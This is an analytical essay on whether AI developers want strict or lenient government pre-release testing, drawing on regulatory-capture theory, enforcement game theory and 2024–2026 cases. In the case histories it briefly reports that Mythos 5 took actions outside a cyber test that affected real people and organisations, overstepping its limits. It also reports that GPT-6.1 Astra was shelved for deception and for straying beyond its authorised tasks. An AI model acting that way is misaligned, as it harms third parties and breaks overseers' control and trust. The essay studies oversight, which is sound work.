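Companies can also influence the rules. *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a New York Times account of how executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied while the White House was preparing its framework. They argued in private texts, phone calls and video conferences that open models were good for the world and for American innovation. Several of their companies make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them. The framework gave the companies the exemption for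 open models that they had argued for, though officials may have had their own reasons for including it.

The government also puts pressure on the companies. The export controls on Anthropic's models were a heavier penalty than anything in the June 2026 order. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company has since listed "disproportionate regulatory action" among the dangers of its stance on AI safety. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

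A developer that is afraid of the government may give government testers more access than it would like. But if officials can punish a company at their discretion, the company also has a reason to win their favor, which may have little to do with how safe its models are.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Only the revenue figure is real.

Suppose a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue of $185 million a day by a tenth, or $18.5 million a day. If a strict review delayed the model's release by 30 days, the company would lose about $550 million in revenue.

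Suppose also that the model has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. The strict review described earlier caught 80% of dangerous models and the lenient one caught 10%, a gap of 70 percentage points. Strictness therefore raises the chance of catching a flaw by 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4 percentage points. If an uncaught flaw would cost society $100 billion, including $10 billion for the company, the expected savings from strictness are:

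Society: 0.014 × $100 billion = $1.4 billion

Company: 0.014 × $10 billion = $140 million

Under a stricter review, the company would give up $550 million to save $140 million, so it prefers the lenient one. The trade looks good for society if the company's lost revenue is a fair measure of what users lose by waiting. That assumption is rough, because society loses much less than the company does when a customer buys from a rival instead.

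Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the company's preference:

| Assumption changed | Delay costs the company | Strictness saves the company | Strictness saves society | Company prefers | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $550 million | $140 million | $1.4 billion | Lenient | Strict |
| Strict review adds 5 days | $92 million | $140 million | $1.4 billion | Strict | Strict |
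| Strict review adds 90 days | $1.7 billion | $140 million | $1.4 billion | Lenient | Lenient |
| Chance of a flaw is 10% | $550 million | $700 million | $7 billion | Strict | Strict |
| Flaw costs the company $50 billion | $550 million | $700 million | $1.4 billion | Strict | Strict |
| Only 15% of the lost revenue is lost profit | $83 million | $140 million | $1.4 billion | Strict | Strict |

With the original figures, a stricter review benefits the company if it adds less than about seven and a half days of delay, and benefits society if it adds less than about 76. Their interests conflict when the delay falls between those limits. The upper limit is ten times the lower one because society's loss from a flaw is ten times the company's. Making the company bear more of the harm would narrow the range. Giving testers enough computing power to finish in a week could avoid the conflict without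 changing anyone's incentives.

The result can also depend on the difference between revenue and profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, the figure in the table's last row. But that average is calculated after subtracting the costs of research and of computing power the company has already committed to buy, and delaying a model doesn't reduce those costs. Lost profit is therefore probably more than 15% of lost revenue, and the company's preference changes at about 25%.

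False alarms, however, give the company a reason to prefer a lenient review. The strict review wrongly failed 10% of safe models and the lenient one 1%. If each false alarm adds another 30 days of delay, strictness costs the company a further $49 million on average. That is a modest sum for this company, but a smaller developer with one product and little cash might not survive a false alarm.

The 2% is the most uncertain number, because no one has a reliable estimate of how often a frontier model contains a $100 billion flaw. A company that believes its safety work is good will use a lower figure. At 0.5%, even society would be slightly better off with the lenient review, so such a company can argue for one in good faith.

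### Reasons to want a strict review

The example assumes a flaw would cost the company $10 billion but doesn't say where the loss comes from. Part of it would be damage to the company's reputation with customers, staff and investors. A reputation for caution can also bring in business. The technology newsletter Newcomer argues that Anthropic's support for regulation is sincere and has helped its sales.

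A company's concern for its reputation protects the public mainly against harm that people can trace to its model. If a criminal breaks into a hospital's network with a model's help, investigators may never learn which model was used. A disaster would also damage trust in the whole industry and might bring new rules for everyone, so the company responsible would suffer only part of the reputational damage.

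Legal liability works even if customers don't care, but the injured person has to find the responsible company and prove the connection. Liability may also add less than expected where customers already bear the cost of accidents. When Tsoy extended the mathematical model to make the provider liable for accidents, the result was similar to the one without liability, probably because the provider was already paying for part of the accidents through lower fees. Liability should matter more for bystanders, who can't use a contract to make the provider pay.

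Business customers can demand safety more effectively than individuals because they buy in bulk and negotiate. A bank that uses a model to manage customer accounts will want evidence that it doesn't leak data or make unauthorised payments. But the bank has much less reason to pay for safeguards against the model's use in making biological weapons, because a stranger's misuse would not harm the bank more than anyone else. Customer demand therefore gives AI companies a reason to accept strict reliability tests, but only a weak reason to accept the tests governments care about most.

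Government testing also gives developers free expertise, since a private company can't simply hire people to tell it classified facts about weapons and cyberattacks. If the testers find a jailbreak before release, the developer can fix it before customers or journalists discover it. A lenient test is useless for this, so a developer that wants to learn about its model should want skilled testers with good access. But it may still prefer a short review and a private report, and resist any obligation to act on the results.

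The last incentive comes from competition, because much of what a company loses by waiting goes to rivals that don't wait. Suppose four-fifths of the $550 million loss in the example comes from customers switching between developers. If every developer had to wait 30 days, the switching would roughly cancel out and the company would lose about $110 million, less than the $140 million that a strict review saves it. The company would then support a strict review for every developer but resist one that applied only to itself.

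In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to study an extreme version of this problem, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking less care, and the winner's level of care determines the risk of disaster. The teams may all cut corners even though each would be better off if none of them did.

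Mowshowitz finds a similar position in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whether or not rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This position follows from the argument about rivals, but it is also convenient for a company that doesn't expect an industry-wide rule.

No American rule would delay every rival equally. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has warned investors that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster. Even a month's delay for every company can have unequal effects, because the leading developer loses a month of sales at a high price, while a company close behind may use the time to catch up.

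### No review, an easy review, or a hard one for rivals

A company that dislikes strict reviews might prefer no review at all to a lenient one, because skipping review saves staff time and avoids the risk of leaks. A lenient review is better for the company only if the approval is worth more than the trouble of taking part. If customers ignored government tests and officials never punished companies for staying out, most developers would have little reason to seek even an easy pass. As official approval becomes more valuable, a company has more reason both to take part and to want an easy test.

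A lenient review may be better for the public than no review, because it catches a few dangerous models, or it may be worse, because people trust the models that pass. Two formal models give conflicting results on a related question, whether a minimum safety standard can backfire. Tsoy found that a minimum standard raises spending on safety, although a very strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model with one provider and one customer, Benjamin Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that a weak standard could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the lack of competition among customers in the earlier model. Neither formal model accounts for the false confidence that a lenient approval can create.

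A company may also want a strict review because it could hold back competitors. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. In one test, he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that limits were higher in states where farmers had more trucks and where railway journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

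Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more, because the competitors then sell less or charge higher prices. Suppose a compulsory review costs each developer $20 million a quarter. That would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million a quarter. The larger company might gain even if the review didn't make models safer.

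In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear in order to capture its regulators. Masnick quotes an account in which executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions and so secure their position as market leaders. Those executives had their own products to protect. Their worry shows that competitors expected strict rules to help the leaders, but it is weak evidence of why the leaders wanted them.

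A different complaint is that the secrecy of the White House framework could favour large companies. Officials previewed it in August but generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. More than two dozen organisations asked the president to publish it, warning in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which usually campaigns against regulation. Stan (2026) makes the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

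Secrecy could plausibly favour companies that know the rules. They can plan their releases around the review, gather the right evidence early and tell customers what to expect. A start-up that doesn't know the rules may not know whether its model is likely to be covered. But the review is voluntary, so a start-up can release its model without one, and open models are exempt anyway. The disadvantage becomes serious only if customers, insurers or government buyers begin to expect models to have passed the review. Even then, secrecy would favour every company at the preview, including Meta and Nvidia, which had reason to fear the stricter rules that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted.

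A company's public support for strict rules is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that feared a catastrophe and one that hoped to burden its competitors might ask Congress for the same law. How a company acts when a strict review would hurt it more than its rivals is better evidence.

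## What AI developers have done when reviews threatened to cost them

Since 2024, AI developers have several times faced a review that could delay a product, or a test result that gave them reason not to sell it. Their actions are usually on record, but most accounts of their motives come from unnamed sources or from the companies themselves, and often more than one motive could explain what a company did.

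### The 90-day window that became 30

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June 2026 executive order on 21 May, but rejected it hours beforehand. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before trusted partners received it, while the order he signed allowed up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, which does not name them.

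David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser, reportedly raised the concerns that led Trump to drop the draft. Sacks is a technology investor who has long argued for light regulation, so he may have objected without any developer's prompting. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought the signed order was otherwise much the same as the drafts companies had complained about.

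The cut fits the incentive argument but supports it less than it seems to, because the window was voluntary in both versions and a developer could always have offered three days. Companies had a reason to fight over an optional maximum only if they expected it to become normal practice or a legal requirement, and Cooksey writes that the industry still fears it will become a legal requirement. An official with no interest in the companies' profits might also have thought 90 days too long. In the worked example above, society was better off with the lenient review once the strict one took more than about 76 days longer.

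The push for 14 days looks more like a wish for leniency, because two weeks is too short for most uplift trials with human volunteers. But this order covers only hacking tests, which testers with enough computing power might finish in that time.

### Bills and campaign money

OpenAI has twice proposed voluntary testing as a substitute for state rules. In March 2025 it suggested to the White House that companies get relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government, Bloomberg reported. In August it proposed in a letter to California governor Gavin Newsom that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI, as OpenAI had done a year earlier.

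The company made these proposals publicly, and it can reasonably want one set of rules instead of fifty. But CAISI's tests currently give developers no legal immunity. The California proposal would have given legal value to the agreement with CAISI itself, whatever the tests found. A developer would then gain most from the least demanding agreement CAISI would sign.

Other developers were divided over state regulation of AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied in 2025 for a ten-year ban on it, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September.

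Campaign money went to both opponents and supporters of stricter AI regulation, but more went to opponents. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's safety bill for frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

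Brockman's money was personal, so it is not strictly evidence about OpenAI. Neither the California nor the New York law makes a government test a condition of release. The spending shows that people with large stakes in AI will pay a great deal to avoid some kinds of regulation, but not what they would do to a test.

### Late access and short tests, 2024–2025

At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not given UK AISI pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. This was a fair point, because UK AISI was a few months old and nobody had yet settled how to give a government safe access to an unreleased model.

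OpenAI has reportedly limited the time allowed for testing its own models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days with new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

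Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the early release as experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google told Time magazine that it had given UK AISI the model only after the public release.

In each of these cases the company kept its launch date and shortened or postponed the safety work. Automation is a fair answer to part of the complaint, but it doesn't explain why a safety report should come out after the product.

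Access had improved greatly by the summer of 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said UK AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model, according to a wire report by Sandle. Narayan was speaking for a voluntary system that he oversees, and "access" could mean anything from a month with a model without safeguards to a weekend with the finished product. In the United States, the May 2026 agreements brought Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI into CAISI's testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic updated their existing agreements. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory clearance of new models. The companies may have signed partly to avoid such a requirement, although the negotiations had presumably begun much earlier.

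### The dispute over UK AISI's access

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, went only to vetted users. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. UK AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model that week, so at first this looked like a decision by Anthropic alone.

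Britain's Cabinet Office said publicly only that UK AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. But Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the news had prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a related fear in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future, under a framework it refused to publish.

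UK AISI could presumably still have bought access to Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only after its public release. The model's safeguards would then have blocked many of the requests the institute most needed to try.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first. The official added that the developers were American and that Washington had followed the same policy with every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico relied on that official and one other unnamed person (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). A British official then confirmed the report to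 Bloomberg. The request is therefore fairly well established, though its text and date are not public.

It is less clear what each company did. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. It declined to comment to Politico on the request. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test these models, but neither company had confirmed this. OpenAI may have withheld its models, or it may only have been asked to.

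A commercial motive is plausible for Anthropic. On 4 August UK AISI published a report on its tests of the previous model, Mythos 5, which was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. When Mythos 5.1 came out four weeks later, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The safety report published with the model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), gave recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason. A company in that position might well want a pause in testing by the institute that had embarrassed it, but the timing is the only evidence that Anthropic had this motive.

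Pressure from the US government explains more of Anthropic's decision. The restriction applied to foreign organisations in general, not just to UK AISI. Anthropic also knew the possible consequences of defying the government, because the export controls in June had barred foreign nationals from its two newest models. METR, an independent evaluation group, still examined Mythos 5.1 before release, so the company did not avoid outside testing altogether.

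The dates do not fully fit this explanation. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the model came out on September 1, so UK AISI would have had to test it in August. Either the request came earlier than Butcher reports or Anthropic guessed what officials wanted. A standing policy, as the American official described it, would explain the timing. It would not explain why UK AISI tested Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

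Government pressure and commercial interest are also hard to separate here, because a company that needs Washington's permission to sell abroad has a strong reason to do what Washington asks. This motive differs from wanting an easy test, but the effect on UK AISI was the same.

The administration reversed its request in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

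The companies' later conduct is some evidence about their motives. On 23 October Anthropic published its investigation of the Mythos 5 incident alongside an independent report by UK AISI. Its November safety report on Mythos 5.2 had a section on testing by UK AISI, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI also gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), although the published summary doesn't state whether this was before release. Anthropic could have found reasons to avoid UK AISI after October if it had wanted to, but it evidently kept working with the institute, so its absence in September probably had more to do with Washington than with the August report.

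### Claude Mythos Preview

In the best-known case of restraint, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. There was evidence for Anthropic's stated reason. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

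Ordinary customers waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If selling the model to all customers would have added a tenth to that, as the worked example above assumed for a new model, the 60-day wait cost about $760 million in revenue. The true figure could be far lower, because the model takes computing power to run and Glasswing's members may have paid to use it.

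Other motives may have contributed. Computing power was scarce, and a limited release uses less of it. The restriction also drew a lot of attention. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the model, according to Jones, and Canada's finance minister called it serious enough to concern all of his counterparts. Banks that hear such concerns from their own governments may become more willing to buy Anthropic's security products. If Anthropic was well ahead of its rivals, investigators of an unusually skilled AI attack would have looked at its model first, so Anthropic would have received more of the blame than a developer normally would.

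In the last of these, the commercial incentive favours the public. It no longer does once several companies sell models that are equally good at hacking, because an attack is then harder to trace to any one of them.

For Fable 5's general release in June, Anthropic set the model's safeguards to be overcautious, so they sometimes caught harmless requests and passed them to a weaker model. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and the company said it had accepted these false positives to release the model "both safely and quickly". Within weeks the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, over concerns that users could get round the safeguards. The government's standard in June was stricter even than the one Anthropic had applied to itself in April. We can't infer from a company's willingness to hold back a model on its own judgment how it will respond when a reviewer disagrees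 with it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

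OpenAI lost its work on that version and perhaps a month or two of sales of an improved model. The loss was probably modest by industry standards, because the company had launched Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models on the 22nd. A developer with nothing else new to sell would have found the decision harder.

OpenAI would have had good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about profit. A model that lies to its users or exceeds its instructions first harms the customers who trust it with their email or code, and OpenAI relies on its own models for research. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that served its customers perfectly but also helped someone make a pathogen.

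OpenAI seems to have cancelled the product because internal testers found a problem and managers listened. The reported faults were specific. OpenAI may also have wanted to look careful, since the decision came during a month of intense public argument about AI safety, but companies don't normally need to cancel a product to get that kind of publicity.

### Support for federal legislation

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to admit outside evaluators. In the same period, Amodei called for outside evaluators to have access like an employee's, and Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models,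 an idea that came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

None of this has required much sacrifice from the companies. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and companies can withdraw their endorsements or outweigh them with private lobbying over the details. The incentive argument also predicts such support, since a review does a company less commercial harm when its rivals have to wait too.

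OpenAI's position still differs from the one it took in 2025, when it wanted companies to get relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary testing. The newsletter Transformer reported in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws. Continued support for a bill that binds OpenAI without giving it that relief would be better evidence of the company's intentions than its endorsement was.

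### What the public doesn't see

Most of these episodes became public because someone talked to a journalist or a company made an announcement, and neither is likely to expose an ordinary lenient review. A developer that wants an easy test can hand over the model ten days before launch instead of thirty, answer the testers' technical questions slowly, or leave out a tool that the model needs to perform at its best. These tactics attract less attention than refusing access, and the testers' report would look much like one on a safe model.

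No public case shows a developer quietly weakening a CAISI test, but that is poor evidence that it has never happened. Even if developers often bargained for weaker tests, outsiders would see about as much of it as they do now, particularly since officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The two cases of restraint are equally limited as evidence, because in both the company ran the tests, chose the pass mark and made the decision. A more informative case would be one in which government testers found a danger to people outside the company that the developer's own staff had missed, shortly before an expensive launch with a rival close behind.

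Even without such a case, researchers could learn a good deal from routine records. Carpenter and his colleagues could detect the effect of deadlines on drug reviews because the FDA's approval dates are public for more than a thousand drugs. An equivalent list for AI would show when testers received each model, which version they had, what they asked for and didn't get, and when the developer released the model. Researchers could then check whether testers get less time when a competitor is about to launch. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI publishes such a list.

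## When cooperation between reviewer and company becomes capture

Testers who suspect that a developer is handing over models late or withholding a useful tool can complain and risk the relationship, or keep quiet and work with what they have. Regulators in other industries face the same choice, and many try hard to keep the relationship. They often have good reasons, but those reasons can lead them to put the company's interests ahead of the public's through a series of small concessions.

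### Why regulators cooperate

A company usually knows far more about its product than the regulator does, and it shares more information with people it trusts. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, argues that companies are more willing to report a newly discovered problem when they expect the agency to help solve it rather than impose a rigid new rule. Rules also fit some cases badly. Scholz describes a California manufacturer that convinced the local air pollution agency that a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber the law required. The switch saved the company millions of dollars.

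Friendly inspectors also learn more from people inside the company who disagree with their bosses. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes coal mine safety directors and nursing home managers who took an inspector aside, said head office had refused to pay for a repair, and pointed out where to look. Inspectors who behaved like police from the start learned little. A safety team at an AI developer could use government testers as allies in the same way, but only if it trusted them not to overreact.

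Trust also gives companies opportunities to cheat. Scholz cites interviews in which many workplace safety inspectors recalled at least one company that had taken advantage of a relaxed inspection.

### The enforcement game

Scholz used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a company will cooperate honestly with a friendly regulator. In Scholz's example, a company chooses whether to comply in good faith or evade, and a pollution agency chooses whether to be flexible or to enforce every rule. The table gives the company's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution. Scholz estimated the outcomes for mutual cooperation and mutual hostility from real California cases, and made up the other two.

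| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

If the company and the agency met only once, the company would save $1 million by evading, whatever the agency did. The agency would cut another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the company did. So the company would evade and the agency would be strict, which would cost the company $3 million and cut 75 tons, although both would prefer the result of cooperating.

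But they meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Scholz recommends that the agency play "tit for tat". The agency starts flexible, turns strict in the round after the company evades the rules, and becomes flexible again once the company complies. With these figures, a company does best by cooperating if it values a dollar in the next round at more than 50 cents today. Scholz puts the value for an average industrial company at about 80 cents.

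This result assumes that the agency always finds out by the end of the round what the company did. AI testers can't count on that, so it is worth adding a probability, q, that the agency detects an evasion in any one round. Suppose the company values each round at 0.9 of the one before, and the agency stays strict for good once it catches an evasion. Honest cooperation costs $2 million a round, which adds up to 2/(1 − 0.9), or $20 million in today's money. Permanent strictness costs $3 million a round, or $30 million. If C is the expected cost (in millions) of evading until the agency notices, then:

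C = 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × C + q × 30]

The company pays $1 million now. By the next round, the agency has either missed the evasion, which puts the company back where it started, or caught it. Evasion and honesty cost the same when C is 20, which gives q = 1/9. Honest cooperation therefore pays only if the agency has at least about an 11% chance of detecting evasion each round. The answer is the same with the payoffs that game theorists often use for this problem: 5 points for cheating a cooperative partner, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual hostility.

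Small changes to the game raise the required chance of detection well above 11%. A company that values the next round at 0.8 instead of 0.9 stays honest only if the chance is at least 25%. The threshold also rises in proportion to what the company gains by evading. If evasion saved $4 million a round instead of $1 million, the agency would need a 44% chance of detecting it, and above $9 million even certain detection would not be enough. A developer about to launch against a close rival may be beyond that limit, because one release can be worth more to it than years of good relations with the testers.

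Forgiveness also raises the share of evasions the agency must catch to deter cheating. Under tit for tat, a company caught evading spends $4 million to comply under strict enforcement for one round, and then the agency trusts it again. Getting caught costs the company an extra $2 million one round later, worth $1.8 million today, while evading saves it $1 million. The agency now has to catch at least 56% of evasions for honesty to be the less expensive choice.

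If the agency cannot retaliate, cooperation breaks down. Evading costs the company $1 million per round, or $10 million in total, while honesty still costs $20 million. The probability of detection no longer matters, because evading costs less even if the agency detects it every time.

An agency with full legal powers can still end up like this. Scholz points out that if companies reward a flexible agency with political support, and the agency values that support more than 25 tons of pollution, it will be flexible whether or not they comply. The companies will then evade in every round. Scholz calls this "the enforcement equivalent of capture".

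CAISI starts close to this position because it cannot impose penalties itself. Its testers could tell other agencies that a developer had withheld something, or they could stop testing, but stopping would hardly bother a developer that wanted less testing.

### The pyramid of sanctions

Scholz's agency can only be flexible or strict. Ayres and Braithwaite think a regulator needs a range of responses, which they picture as a pyramid. The regulator mostly works at the bottom, using persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. A company that reforms can move back down.

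The steps in the middle matter because a regulator often can't use a drastic penalty for an ordinary offence. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Stations know this will almost never happen, so the threat has little influence on them. The American government was in a similar position in June 2026, with few options between a voluntary order and export controls.

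Gradual escalation also discourages stalling. If delay carries no penalty, a company can save money by arguing with the regulator for months over a fix it will eventually have to make. It has less reason to argue if each month brings a heavier penalty or more inspections.

Companies willing to follow the rules may also need to see the regulator punish those that cheat. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5%. The percentages are one official's impression, but the reasoning applies to AI developers, who lose customers if they wait for tests that a rival skips.

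An effective threat may rarely be carried out, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it works. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky identified a group of regulators that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, which they called "benign big guns". The central bank, for example, could take over a commercial bank. Companies may have behaved well because of these powers, or may have stopped believing that regulators would use them. The public record would show few penalties in either case.

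There is some evidence against the theory. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing home industry and compared their answers with official compliance records. They found partial support for the idea that executives comply when they expect inspectors to detect violations, but no support for the idea that more likely or more severe penalties make a difference. The penalties available to the inspectors covered a narrow range, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a very severe one. But the results suggest that getting caught can be unpleasant enough by itself to change behaviour, at least for a nursing home manager who has to face the inspector again.

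The pyramid also gives regulators a lot of discretion. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that regulators like the theory partly because it justifies the professional autonomy they want. A company has more to gain from influencing a regulator if officials can decide case by case how tough to be.

### Letting outsiders see what the regulator sees

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the conditions that build trust between regulators and companies also make corruption and capture easier. The Australian study found that regulators prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same companies, or hired many inspectors from the industry. This could be because cooperation made prosecution unnecessary or because the inspectors became too lenient. CAISI and UK AISI share at least the first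 two features, since they deal mainly with a handful of developers in one industry.

The usual remedies for capture are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but both make it harder to build trust. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party instead, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. The third party would see all the information available to the regulator, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

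Letting an independent group see the evidence and sue would make capture more expensive. Suppose a company could gain $3 million from a lenient regulator, and winning over any one organisation costs $2 million in lobbying. Winning over the regulator alone is worth the money, but winning over both the regulator and the group would cost $4 million, more than the company would gain. The company may also find that one of them can't be bought at any price. If the group's leaders do sell out, its members can replace them or start a rival group.

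An outside group may also be too aggressive and insist on penalties even when the company is cooperating. A later study by Scholz of 34 American states found that workplace safety enforcement worked less well where workers were more involved. But Scholz measured involvement by complaints per worker, and Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also expect groups to become more reasonable once they have real influence and can see what cooperation achieves.

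*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* makes a different criticism, that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. An outside group may have its own interests, and a company can influence it through funding, access or flattery without offering a bribe.

In AI testing, the third party could be a private evaluator independent of the developer, or another country's institute. It would need security clearance to see classified results, which rules out most campaign groups. When the US government asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished, it removed one of the few organisations able to check the American results before release.

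### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when an industry steers a regulator or reviewer away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. People often use the word more loosely, for any decision that pleases a company. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents and found that organisations that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. An accusation of capture from someone who lost the argument is therefore weak evidence that it happened.

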